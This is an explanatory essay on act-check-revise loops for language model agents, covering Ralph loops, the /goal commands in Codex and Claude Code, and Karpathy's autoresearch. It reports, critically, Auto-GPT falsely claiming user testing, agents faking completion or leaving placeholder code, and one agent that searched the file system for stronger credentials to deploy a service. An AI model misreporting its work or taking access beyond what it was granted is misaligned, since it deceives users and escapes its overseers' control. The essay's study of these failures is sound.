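# Can one act, check and revise loop let language model agents handle many kinds of task?

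## What the loop is and what its checks can do

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, both writes text and chooses actions. It can search the web, run code, edit a file or fill in a form, then use the result to choose its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory, runs any checks and enforces the stopping rules. The transcript records what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.

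By default, an agent stops when its model judges the task finished, and nothing checks that judgment. In a goal-verification loop, the agent acts, a check compares the result with a stated goal, and the agent revises until the check passes or the loop reaches a limit. The idea became fashionable among programmers in June 2026, under the slogan that people should stop prompting their agents and design the loops that prompt them. *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines loops broadly as agents repeating cycles of work until they meet a stop condition. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) reserves the term for something a person writes and gives to the harness: a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. This kind of loop runs on top of the cycle of thinking and calling tools that every harness already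 has.

Suppose someone asks an agent to plan five dinners for a family of four. The groceries must cost less than $80, nothing may contain peanuts, and no dish may take more than forty minutes. These requirements are the goal condition, the written statement of what must be true for the loop to stop. The agent drafts a menu and a shopping list, and the harness looks up each item's price in the shop's catalogue. A checker, which is whatever decides whether the goal is met, adds up the prices and scans the ingredients. The total is $92. The harness returns that figure to the agent, which swaps the salmon for lentils. The new total is $78, so the check passes and the loop stops.

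Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, divides the loop into four stages (execute, observe, compare, correct) and emphasizes observation most, which should obtain the result by a different route from the one that produced it. If the checker had added up the prices in the agent's own list instead of using the catalogue, a price that the agent had guessed would have passed. After a correction, the loop returns to observation, so the corrected version is checked too.

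The rules for stopping a loop need as much design as its checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a hard cap on rounds, a budget and a way to detect when the work has stopped improving. Macedo adds that a loop should end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and that running out of budget must never count as success. A loop that fails can also return to an earlier state or pass the task to a person instead of giving up, according to the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026).

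### Three claims in one

A general loop is a goal-verification loop used on different kinds of task without anyone redesigning any part by hand for each kind. The claim that a general loop works consists of three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the same control code runs on any task. This is almost trivially true, because the code only carries a goal, a result and a verdict from one place to another and contains nothing specific to the task. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) call this part of the system plumbing, which includes scheduling, pacing and restarting dead sessions. They argue that users can safely take it ready-made from the big platforms. They think the part that judges the result is harder to delegate when the evidence of success lies outside the transcript.

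A much harder claim is that the same checker works on any task. Addition settles whether the dinners cost less than $80 and has nothing to offer on whether the children will eat them. Macedo arranges checks on a ladder of five levels:

| Level | Kind of check | In the dinner plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic test | The prices add up to less than $80 |
| 2 | Rule applied to the text | No ingredient appears on a list of banned words |
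| 3 | Delayed truth from the world | The plates come back empty |
| 4 | A model scoring against a rubric | A second model finds the menu varied |
| 5 | A person | A parent approves it |

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work, and a judge model is a language model that does the checking. A judge model will return a verdict on anything it is given, so a loop could use one for every task, but this helps only if the verdicts are right often enough to act on. Macedo writes that goals of pure judgement, such as a novel worthy of the Nobel prize, "are not loopable at all". That seems too strong, since a judge model can still stop a loop on such a goal, though it is doubtful whether stopping means the goal has been met. But designers seem to share his caution. He classified by hand the fifty entries of the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and found that half relied mainly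 on a deterministic test, another fifth on a rule, 22 percent on a judge model, and a single loop on a person. He ran none of the fifty, so the count shows where people choose to build loops but is little evidence of where loops succeed.

Even an excellent checker doesn't guarantee that looping will improve the result on every task, because it only identifies errors. The agent still has to fix them without changing what was already right.

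### Why a yes or a no is often too little

If the agent's first three menus cost $140, $118 and $131, a checker that reports only whether the total is below $80 gives the same answer each time. From those answers alone, the agent can't tell that the third menu is worse than the second, so it has no reason to go back to the cheaper one. The dollar total is a granular metric, a measurement fine enough to show whether one attempt is slightly better than the last. With it, the loop can keep the best version so far, discard worse ones, and detect when several rounds have brought no improvement.

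Anthropic similarly advises its users that the more quantitative a check is, the more easily Claude can verify its own work. When a task has no obvious numerical measure, a designer can sometimes create one by asking a yes-or-no judge the same question several times and counting the votes. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, with eight votes per version, and replaced the old version only if the new one won by at least five votes. In their experiments, this rule mainly kept quality close to that of the first draft where repeated repair would have ruined it, but it also gave up some of the gain where repair was going well.

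A fine scale can of course measure the wrong thing finely. The cheapest menu is five nights of rice.

### The loops of 2023

The research behind today's loops dates from the spring of 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones. The details still matter because the results already differed across the three claims.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model draft, criticise and revise its own work on seven tasks, for up to four rounds and without outside information. With GPT-4, the share of sentences that included a long list of required words rose from 15 to 45 percent, and the score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Mathematics results barely changed, rising from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The weak part was the feedback, as ChatGPT's response to the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. Later work confirmed that models correct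 their own reasoning poorly without outside information. With an outside source indicating whether an answer was wrong, the gains exceeded five points.

The favorable dialogue score came from GPT-4's own preferences, so the model was in effect grading its own work, although its choices agreed fairly well with those of human raters. The cycle was the same across tasks, but Madaan and colleagues wrote separate prompts, with worked examples, and chose a stopping condition for each task. When the model invented acronyms, a revision could improve one quality and damage another, so they had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to choose among the versions.

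*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory to the loop. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The same structure ran on household chores in a text game, questions about Wikipedia articles and programming, but each used a different evaluator. For the chores, it was a hand-written rule that caught an agent repeating itself or taking more than thirty actions. For the questions, it was a comparison with the reference answer, which no real user could supply. For the programs, it was a set of tests that the model wrote itself.

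Reflexion's results depended heavily on how reliable its evaluator was. It completed 130 of the 134 chores and raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 percent on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, but lowered it from 80 to 77 percent on MBPP, another standard set. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests the model wrote for itself. Among programs that passed those tests, 1.4 percent were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3 percent on MBPP. Each of these false acceptances (wrong or worsened results that the checker passes) ended a loop too early.

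A further experiment removed the loop's tests and written notes one at a time, on fifty hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent of them, and the full loop solved 68 percent. With notes but no tests, the loop solved only 52 percent, because the agent had no way to detect that a program was already correct and kept editing it. With tests but no notes, it solved 60 percent, the same as GPT-4 alone, because the tests exposed failures but the agent did not manage to fix them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. They blamed a lack of variety in what it tried, which a better checker would not necessarily have fixed.

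Auto-GPT was meant to handle many kinds of task. Toran Bruce Richards, a games developer, released it at the end of March 2023. The user typed in a role and a few goals, and GPT-4 wrote its own list of tasks and worked through it, adding a paragraph of self-criticism at each step. A reviewer for the technology site Tom's Hardware tried it that April, along with a similar program called BabyAGI. When asked for a Windows tutorial, Auto-GPT wrote that it would test the draft on a group of users. About ten seconds later, it wrote that it had refined the text in response to their feedback, although there were no users. When asked for a privacy policy for a company that collects no data, it wrote one listing the data that the company might collect. BabyAGI kept rewriting its task list until the reviewer killed the process.

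Both programs had a loop, but the model could satisfy any check in it by writing a sentence. Xiao (2023) described other problems in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*. He estimated that a small task would cost $14.40, assuming fifty steps that each filled GPT-4's context window, and collected reports of runs that were still going in circles after a whole night. He blamed the repetition on a short list of tools and on GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts. Yang, Yue and He (2023) complained in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* that measurements were scarce at first. Later, on *GAIA* (2023), a set of questions that require browsing and tool use, Auto-GPT running GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, even at the easiest level.

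General agents' scores did recover. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a generalist agent running Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8 percent on GAIA's 165 public questions, at about $4 a question, and that a cheaper model scored nearly as high at about 75 cents a question. These scores reflect both better models and better harnesses, so they don't show how much the loop contributed.

### When a round of checking pays

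Four rates determine whether a round of checking does more good than harm. Dastidar, who works for Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, set them out in July 2026. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong results that the checker flags, and the fix rate *r* is the share of those flagged errors that the agent then repairs. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of correct results that the checker flags as wrong, and the breakage rate *b* is the share of those false alarms after which the agent spoils the correct result.

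All four apply to the dinner plan. A program that searches the ingredients for "peanut" will miss satay sauce, which lowers *c*. One that searches for "nut" will flag butternut squash, which raises *f*. If the agent then replaces a good squash soup with a stew that takes an hour, *b* rises.

Let *p* be the chance that a step is right before the check. After one round the chance becomes

*p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr*

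where the first term counts the correct results that survive and the second counts the errors that the loop catches and repairs. The loop helps only if *(1 − p)cr* exceeds *pfb*.

If, for illustration, *c* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, then *cr* is 0.30 and *fb* is 0.03. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time keeps 77.6 percentage points and gains 6.0, so it rises to 83.6 percent. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time keeps 92.15 points and gains only 1.5, so it falls to about 93.7 percent. The same checker makes the better agent worse because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct work to break. Dastidar also multiplies the chances along a chain of dependent steps, which magnifies the effect. Over ten steps, the weaker agent's chance of getting everything right rises from 11 to 17 percent, while the stronger agent's falls from 60 to 52 percent.

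Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same condition as a ratio. To break even, an agent with starting accuracy *p* must correct wrong answers at *p*/(1 − *p*) times the rate at which it corrupts right ones. That multiplier is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) contains the same identity and notes its relevance to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. A loop that helped last year's model may therefore harm a more accurate model this year, unless the checker has improved too.

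A designer also cannot assume that rates measured on one task will hold on another. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent after it read Mistral's solutions, and Mistral's rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent after it read Llama's. He concludes that the rates are specific to the operation, the population of tasks and the inputs, and are not properties of a model. This is an obstacle for a general loop, because its designer cannot know the rates for a kind of task that nobody has tried.

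A model can also catch an error without being able to fix it, which is why the formula uses separate letters for catching and fixing. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised their wrong answers on an objective question set between 3 and 21 times as often as their right ones. This suggests they had some sense of where the errors were, but their scores hardly changed. In a follow-up that told the models which answers were wrong, two of them fixed about 17 percent of their wrong answers, compared with the 33 percent that guessing again at random would have fixed.

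### What repetition does

Dastidar's formula covers a single round. For many rounds, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already derived a recurrence from two quantities: the chance that a right answer stays right and the chance that a wrong one becomes right. In Dastidar's letters these are 1 − *fb* and *cr*. Putting them into the recurrence shows that endless unconditional repetition brings the chance of a correct result to

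*cr / (cr + fb)*

which is 0.30/0.33, or about 0.91, with the numbers above. Neither paper makes this substitution; it is an extension added here, and it assumes that the rates stay constant and that the rounds are independent. The starting point drops out. An agent that begins at 0.80 climbs towards 0.91 and one that begins at 0.95 sinks towards it, each closing about a third of the remaining distance per round. The same 0.91 is the break-even point for a single round.

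Yang and colleagues found that their curve, computed from one round, matched results over five rounds on a range of models and datasets, but their models only answered the same question again, without tools or outside checks. Wu and colleagues measured the corresponding limit for agents that had to revise every result in every round, and found that it ranged from 0.954 in a favourable setting to 0.289 in a hostile one. They regard constant rates as an approximation that holds only over short stretches. In a stress test with a small model and deliberately mismatched prompts, five forced repairs lowered the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems from 0.700 to 0.116. With suitable prompts, five forced repairs raised it from 0.740 to 0.875.

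The checker may not detect such a slide. In a stress test of this kind, 24 percent of the repairs that turned a correct answer into a wrong one still received a majority of the checker's votes. Wu and colleagues show that the pass rate can even rise while true quality falls, if the checker is weak or its error rates drift.

A goal-verification loop does not repeat unconditionally, however. It stops at the first pass, and this changes the sum. Under the same assumptions, and with no cap on the number of rounds, the illustrative rates give these chances of a correct final result:

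| Chance before checking | One round, no recheck | Endless repetition | Stop at the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.836 | 0.909 | 0.869 |
| 0.95 | 0.937 | 0.909 | 0.953 |

Rechecking the repaired version recovers some of the work that false alarms had spoiled, so the stronger agent now comes out ahead by a third of a percentage point, though it uses extra computing to do so. The remaining errors, nearly 5 percent of all results, are all false acceptances, so they reach the user marked as having passed the check.

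The assumption that rounds are independent is the weakest in this table. A checker that mistakes butternut squash for a nut will repeat the error in every round until the agent removes the squash.

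## Coding tools that work until a goal is met

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, programs that read, write and run software for a user. Since the spring of 2026 both have had a /goal command, which keeps the agent working until a condition the user wrote is true. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, published the idea in 2025 as one line of shell script and named it after Ralph Wiggum, the oblivious and persistent boy in *The Simpsons*.

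### The Ralph loop

*Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (Huntley, 2025) gives an endless shell loop, `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`. Each pass feeds a prompt file to Claude Code and waits for the agent to finish, then the next pass starts a fresh agent on the same file.

Each new agent starts with no record of the last one's work, so all progress has to be saved in files. Huntley kept a folder of specifications, a to-do list in order of priority, and a page of notes on how to build and run the program. On each pass, the agent reads the specifications and the list, picks the most important item, and searches the code to check whether it has already been built. Then it writes the code, runs the tests for that part, updates the list and saves the change. Huntley insists on one item per pass because he finds that results get worse as the context window (the text a model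 can take in at once) fills up.

Tests, type checkers and other analysis tools reject bad code and send the agent back to work, which Huntley calls backpressure. But the loop itself has no check for success. In AI Engineer's *The Great Loops Debate* (2026), a write-up of a conference panel, Huntley described the bare loop as a teaching device that needs an outer controller to decide whether to continue. He was the controller himself while Ralph was building a new programming language called CURSED. He watched the output for bad habits, reworded the prompt, and often threw the to-do list away and had the agent write another.

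He reports that the agent sometimes wrote placeholder code that compiled but didn't do the job. It also missed existing code when searching and wrote the same thing twice. Some mornings nothing compiled, and he had to choose between discarding the night's work and fixing it. The most damaging mistake was his own. The specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, and he didn't notice for a month. A loop that checks its work against a wrong specification will keep building the wrong thing. He expected Ralph to get a new project about 90 percent finished and refused to use it on an existing code base, though he has since attributed that restriction to the weaker models of the time.

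Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, an official plugin with 196,527 installs, adds two ways to stop. Each time the agent tries to end its session, the plugin feeds the prompt back in, until the agent prints an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The phrase alone is a poor check because the agent can print it at any time, a weakness Auto-GPT also had. The plugin also keeps the agent in one session, so Claude Code must eventually make room by summarising the earlier conversation, which is called compaction. "Compaction is the devil," Huntley said in a video quoted in *Unpacking the 'unpossible' AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum* (Sawers, 2026). An agent working from its own summary can drift from the original task.

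Users can attach real checks to the same loop. Sawers describes how Chris Tate, a developer at the web company Vercel, set up such a loop to move a project from the testing tool Jest to another, Vitest. It would run until the tests passed, a Vitest configuration file existed, the Jest one was gone, and no file imported Jest. It would also stop if it reached a limit on rounds, tokens or cost.

*BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses Ralph to turn existing applications into benchmarks for processor simulators, a task further from ordinary programming. The paper presents the acceptance gate as its contribution and the loop as borrowed. To pass the gate, an application must build into one self-contained file, run without crashing, and complete the part of the program that the simulator will study. The gate sets aside applications that cannot be made self-contained. The control code therefore carried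 over to a new kind of task, but people who understood simulators had to design the gate.

### In Codex, the agent audits its own work

Codex gained /goal on 30 April 2026. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's "own version of the Ralph loop" and noted that it seems to work mainly through two prompts inserted at the end of a turn.

According to OpenAI's guide, Codex stores the objective, its budget and its progress in the thread, alongside the conversation and the record of commands and files. After each turn, Codex checks that the goal is still active and within budget, that no other work is pending, and that the user hasn't typed anything. If so, it inserts a prompt that points the agent back to the objective and requires it to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output, before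 declaring the goal complete. If the evidence falls short, the agent chooses the next step and continues.

The agent may start a goal or mark one complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise progress and obstacles, and name the next useful step. Running out of budget doesn't count as success, as Macedo recommends. If an automatic turn makes no tool call, Codex suppresses the next automatic turn to prevent idle looping.

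OpenAI insists that an agent should not mark a goal complete just because the model believes it is probably done. OpenAI's shorter guide, *Follow a goal*, is looser. It says that Codex stops when "it's confident" it has reached the stopping condition, and that users can treat the goal as a background task that needs no monitoring. The looser wording may be closer to what happens, because the audit is an instruction to the same model that did the work. That model can rerun a test, which helps, but it can also misread the objective the same way twice. Agents that check their own solutions also miss errors, as Reflexion's self-written tests did in 2023.

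### In Claude Code, a second model reads the transcript

Claude Code followed in May with a different arrangement, which Anthropic documents in detail. The user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Claude starts work with the condition as its instruction. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

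- *Not yet met*: Claude takes another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- *Met*: the goal clears, and the transcript records it as achieved.
- *Impossible*: the goal clears, and the transcript records a failure.

The small evaluator model doesn't run commands or open files. A condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" works because Claude runs the tests and the output appears in the transcript. If Claude runs the wrong tests, or reports a result without showing the output, the evaluator can't check the tests independently. This falls short of the independent observation that Dastidar recommends. A user who wants that can write a Stop hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs at the end of every turn, and have the script run the tests directly.

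Claude Code enforces limits on run length less strictly than Codex does. The user adds a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether that limit has been reached. Claude Code itself stops the loop if Claude answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool. Failures that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clear the goal. If the connection drops, Claude Code retries three times and then pauses. If a background process is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the evaluation, and after half an hour it prompts Claude to check whether the process is stuck.

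| | Bare Ralph loop | Ralph plugin | /goal in Codex | /goal in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the work is finished | The person watching | The working agent | The working agent, after an audit | A separate small model |
| Basis for the decision | Whatever that person inspects | None beyond an agreed phrase | Files, logs and command output | The transcript |
| Limit on length | None | Number of rounds | Budget | A clause in the condition |

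The /goal commands in Codex and Claude Code have different weaknesses. In Codex, the agent that does the work also judges whether it is finished, so the judge has full access to the evidence but is assessing its own work. Claude Code uses a separate judge, but the working agent determines what evidence that judge sees. Neither company's guide reports how often its design accepts bad work.

The third verdict matters because of an earlier complaint about unsatisfiable requests. A LessWrong post, *ralph wiggum is bad and anthropic should fix it*, had attacked the older plugin's wording for how it treated them. For a June 2026 update, the poster had Claude Fable 5 try /goal. The model's write-up was mostly favourable, and noted that an agent could exit the older plugin only by claiming completion, which it might have to fake. It also reported that asking to stop had no effect on the evaluator,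 and suggested ending any unattended goal with "or document why it isn't achievable". This is one run described by the model itself, but the suggestion is easy to follow.

### Writing a goal condition

OpenAI's standard example concerns an online shop's checkout. The weak goal is "Improve performance". Under the strong goal, Codex must bring p95 latency, the time within which 95 percent of requests finish, below 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. The work isn't done if latency falls only from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it falls to 110 but a correctness test fails. If the benchmark won't run, Codex has to report that. The latency figure also measures partial progress towards the goal.

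A fuller version of the goal restricts Codex to the checkout service, the benchmark's data and the related tests. It also tells the agent to record what changed, the benchmark result and what to try next after each attempt, and what to report if no valid path remains. "Make this better" includes none of these instructions. A goal can also be too narrow. "Fix the failing checkout test" may direct the agent to the wrong place if the fault is in another component that the checkout depends on.

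In *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026), Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes widely read guides to coding agents, gives an example of a goal condition that also checks for stalled progress. Claude must raise a web page's score on Lighthouse, a page-auditing tool, to at least 92 and get the page's main content on screen in under 1.8 seconds. Every turn must improve at least one reported number, and the run ends after two turns without improvement or after ten turns in total.

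A checkable goal can leave out part of what the user wanted. OpenAI replaces "Write docs for this feature" with a page that covers named topics, builds without errors, and lists only commands that match the current program. An agent can verify all of that and still produce a confusing page. Osmani warns that Claude Code's evaluator checks only whether the transcript shows that the stated rules hold, not whether the work is good. Anthropic handles grading against a rubric in a separate product, Claude Managed Agents.

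OpenAI advises against using the command for one-line edits, simple explanations, short code reviews, tasks with vague end points and lists of unrelated work. Anthropic recommends starting with the simplest approach and testing large runs on a small part of the work first, since some of its workflows can start hundreds of agents. It reserves goal-based loops for tasks with verifiable exit criteria. Neither company claims here that one loop suits any task, though they have the most to gain from that claim.

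### A goal that could be met only in part

OpenAI's most ambitious example is a research task involving *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. The paper tests whether neural networks can learn to hedge, that is, to trade in a way that offsets the risk of a financial contract. The tests cover different attitudes to risk, trading costs, and markets with many assets.

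The paper doesn't supply the random seeds, the simulated price paths used for training, or the saved states of the networks, so an exact replay was impossible. "Reproduce the paper" would have been a bad goal, because an agent held to an exact replay could only use up its budget, give up or overclaim. OpenAI instead asked for the strongest reproduction that the available materials allowed. Codex had to attempt every headline result and finish with a report that separated reproduced mechanics, approximate results, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty.

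Codex listed the paper's claims and matched each to the evidence it could obtain. It rebuilt the pricing and hedging calculations and reproduced a reference price under the Heston model, in which a stock's volatility varies randomly. It trained new networks for the main hedging experiments, redrew the central charts, and reproduced the slope relating trading costs to the price of the hedge. It also ran trained checks on the examples with many assets. One of the paper's claims is that the learned strategy comes close to the ideal Heston hedge when trading is free. The sample entry for this claim in OpenAI's guide reads "Close approximate reproduction", followed by a list of what was missing.

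The wording of this goal let Codex finish while admitting that some claims were unproved. But "strongest" has no threshold, so Codex had to decide for itself when it had tried hard enough. OpenAI doesn't give the number of turns, the cost, an outside review of the report or a comparison with an ordinary prompt. The example shows how to write a goal for uncertain work, but it is weak evidence that the loop improved the result.

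### The argument over loop engineering

In an interview published on 2 June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said he no longer prompted Claude himself because he had loops that did it. "My job is to write loops," he said. Five days later Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, advised all programmers to do the same. *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that his post had more than eight million views by mid-July. Some developers suspected that AI companies were promoting the practice because it uses many tokens.

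Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, reports in *The Coming Loop* (2026) that he has had little success with loops on code he cares about. He finds that models write code that is too defensive. When a program fails on a malformed record, the model adds a line to tolerate such records, where a good engineer would make them impossible to write. Each pass of a loop can add another small defence, so the program looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. The model's fix and the engineer's both pass the test suite, so the tests don't guide the loop towards the better one.

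Ronacher also thinks loops work "astonishingly well" for translating code between languages (he has ported a library of his own that way), performance experiments, security scanning and research. He argues that success depends mainly on whether the output has to last or is a mechanical translation of something that exists, rather than on having a verifiable goal, which the tools' makers emphasise. The signal driving the loop can be another model's opinion, as long as it is useful enough to justify another round. Success at code translation is consistent with both views, because the old program's behaviour also provides a precise check. Long-lived code with an excellent test suite would be a better way to compare them. Ronacher's experience suggests that loops would still do badly there, though he is only one, demanding programmer.

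Osmani, who named the practice, called himself sceptical of it in his post *Loop Engineering*, published on the same day as Steinberger's. He warned that token costs vary wildly and wrote that "done" is a claim and not a proof. He expected the quality of his own product to suffer if he relied entirely on loops. By August, he had asked an agent to study competitors and draft changes to close the gaps, read its research, and almost published the changes without examining them closely. They would have made the product more complicated for little gain, and he wrote that he had come close to delegating the judgment as well as the task.

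At the panel that AI Engineer wrote up, the sceptics Dex Horthy and Greg Pstrucha accepted unattended loops for mechanical work with a clear specification and good tests. They objected to letting a loop decide whether it had built the right thing. Pstrucha's team thinks it is worth paying about $5 per proposed code change for automated security checks, because the checks find real problems that human reviewers missed. Huntley, who argued the other side, described a danger of agents that keep trying. One agent whose credentials were too weak to deploy a web service searched the file system for stronger ones.

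Macedo proposes to judge cost by dividing the money spent by the number of changes that pass verification, and notes that practitioners almost never measure this ratio.

### Evidence since June

Lulla and colleagues reviewed the practitioners' writing up to July and found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits. In August they searched 36,487 public software projects and confirmed autonomous loops in 217 of them, or 0.59 percent. Of these, 180 ran in response to events in the project, mostly to review proposed changes automatically. Typing /goal on a laptop leaves no public trace, so the search is weak evidence of how common that command is. One project's log is also a reason for caution about success signals. It held 6,290 runs of an automated agent, but the agent had not started in any of the runs the researchers checked.

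They have also designed an experiment that would give agents the same coding problems with and without /goal, under equal limits on time and tokens, and score the results with tests the agents never see. They had not run it when they published.

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a measurement so far. It contains 112 long programming tasks drawn from university courses, public projects and series of research papers. Each task consists of units that build on one another, and the tests for finished units continue to apply, so an agent that breaks earlier work loses credit. Adding an outer loop that sent the agent back to unfinished work raised the number of tasks solved from 19 to 28 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and from 16 to 24 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Every combination of model and harness improved except one, which solved no tasks with or without the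 loop.

Continuing also uses more computing, so the gain can't be credited to checking alone. The choice of harness made a bigger difference. Without the outer loop, GPT-5.4 solved 15 tasks in Codex and 5 in a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent. Under every kind of loop Li and colleagues examined, agents sometimes broke units they had already finished.

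## Autoresearch: improving a single number

Autoresearch protects finished work by undoing every change that fails to improve a measured score. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, released it as a small public project in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). An agent tries overnight to improve the training of a small language model, and the researcher reads the log in the morning.

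### One file, five minutes, one score

The project has three main files. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and evaluation code, and nobody changes it. `train.py` contains the model and its training code, and the agent may rewrite any of it. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which the human edits.

The agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and reads the score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it reverts to the previous version. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. There is no target score, and the agent continues until someone stops it.

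Fixing each run at five minutes makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each example, but it gets through fewer examples in that time. A drawback, which Karpathy acknowledges, is that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, and lower is better. The evaluation code runs the model over text that it did not train on. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it takes the probability *p* that the model had given to the token that actually came next. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which uses the same score, describes a calculation that amounts to

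*val_bpb = −Σ ln p / (B ln 2)*

where *B* is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total into bits, and dividing by bytes makes the score independent of how finely the text is cut into tokens. A model that guessed every byte at random would score 8. Karpathy's starting version scores about 0.991, and the improvements show up in the second and third decimal places, so this is a granular metric in the fullest sense.

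### What 700 experiments found

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training became 11 percent faster. This is better evidence than the agent's own log, because the agent had not used the larger model to choose the changes. But the 20 changes were tested together, so a few could be useless. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that some gains from one session did not recur in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile". He also acknowledged the risk of overfitting, where hundreds of experiments against the same validation text favour changes that suit the quirks of that text.

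Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automatic tuning of machine learning systems, which Google and others had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, giving nine methods the same starting version and 24 hours of GPU time, with three runs each. The classical methods used no language model and could adjust only 14 settings, within ranges that people had chosen.

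| Method | Average best val_bpb |
|---|---|
| Starting version | about 0.991 |
| Agent editing the code, small open model | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| Best classical method | 0.9768 |
| Classical method with some proposals revised by Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The difference between Opus and the best classical method is far smaller than the variation between runs, so with the models of early 2026, an old statistical optimizer could find about as much improvement on this task as an agent could. But the optimizer needs someone to supply a list of settings and their ranges, and most tasks don't come with one.

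### From training models to ordinary software

Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran a variant of the loop on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old engine for turning templates into web pages. The agent's script ran the tests and a speed benchmark after each change. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, counted 93 saved changes from about 120 experiments. On the benchmark, Liquid became 53 percent faster and allocated 61 percent fewer objects in memory. Replacing a pattern-matching search with a plain search for single bytes alone cut parsing time by about 12 percent.

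In his announcement, reproduced on Shopify's engineering blog, Lütke called the result "probably somewhat overfit" but praised the ideas in it. If he is right, templates unlike those in the benchmark will gain less than 53 percent. Willison credits much of the success to Liquid's 974 unit tests, which could catch changes that broke something. The benchmark rewarded any increase in speed, including from such changes.

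Shopify's blog also describes an engineer who wanted to shorten the 19.1 seconds it took to build the company's interface library. He first asked an agent to do it in one long prompt, and the result didn't build at all. He then put an agent in a keep-or-revert loop, and it found that the build was processing 580 component files when only 105 needed it. The build became 65 percent faster. Some of the agent's other ideas were what he calls ugly hacks, such as removing a lot of files, and he threw these out by hand. The post doesn't give the speedup without them.

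### How far "any metric" stretches

Karpathy claimed that agents could do this for any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient proxy. The control code does seem reusable. *RoboPhD* (2026) kept his greedy loop and replaced the training script with arbitrary task evaluators. But his condition alone excludes many metrics. If a metric takes a month to show the effect of a change, as a shop's sales might, the loop gets twelve experiments a year instead of twelve an hour. The harder problem is that a metric can be quick to evaluate but also easy to satisfy in ways nobody wanted.

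In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test outside model training. They run an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran, and needed code to find which verses appear in an error-filled transcript of a recitation and where each begins. The score added up three kinds of error, and a blank file scored 2.0. Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts of up to an hour.

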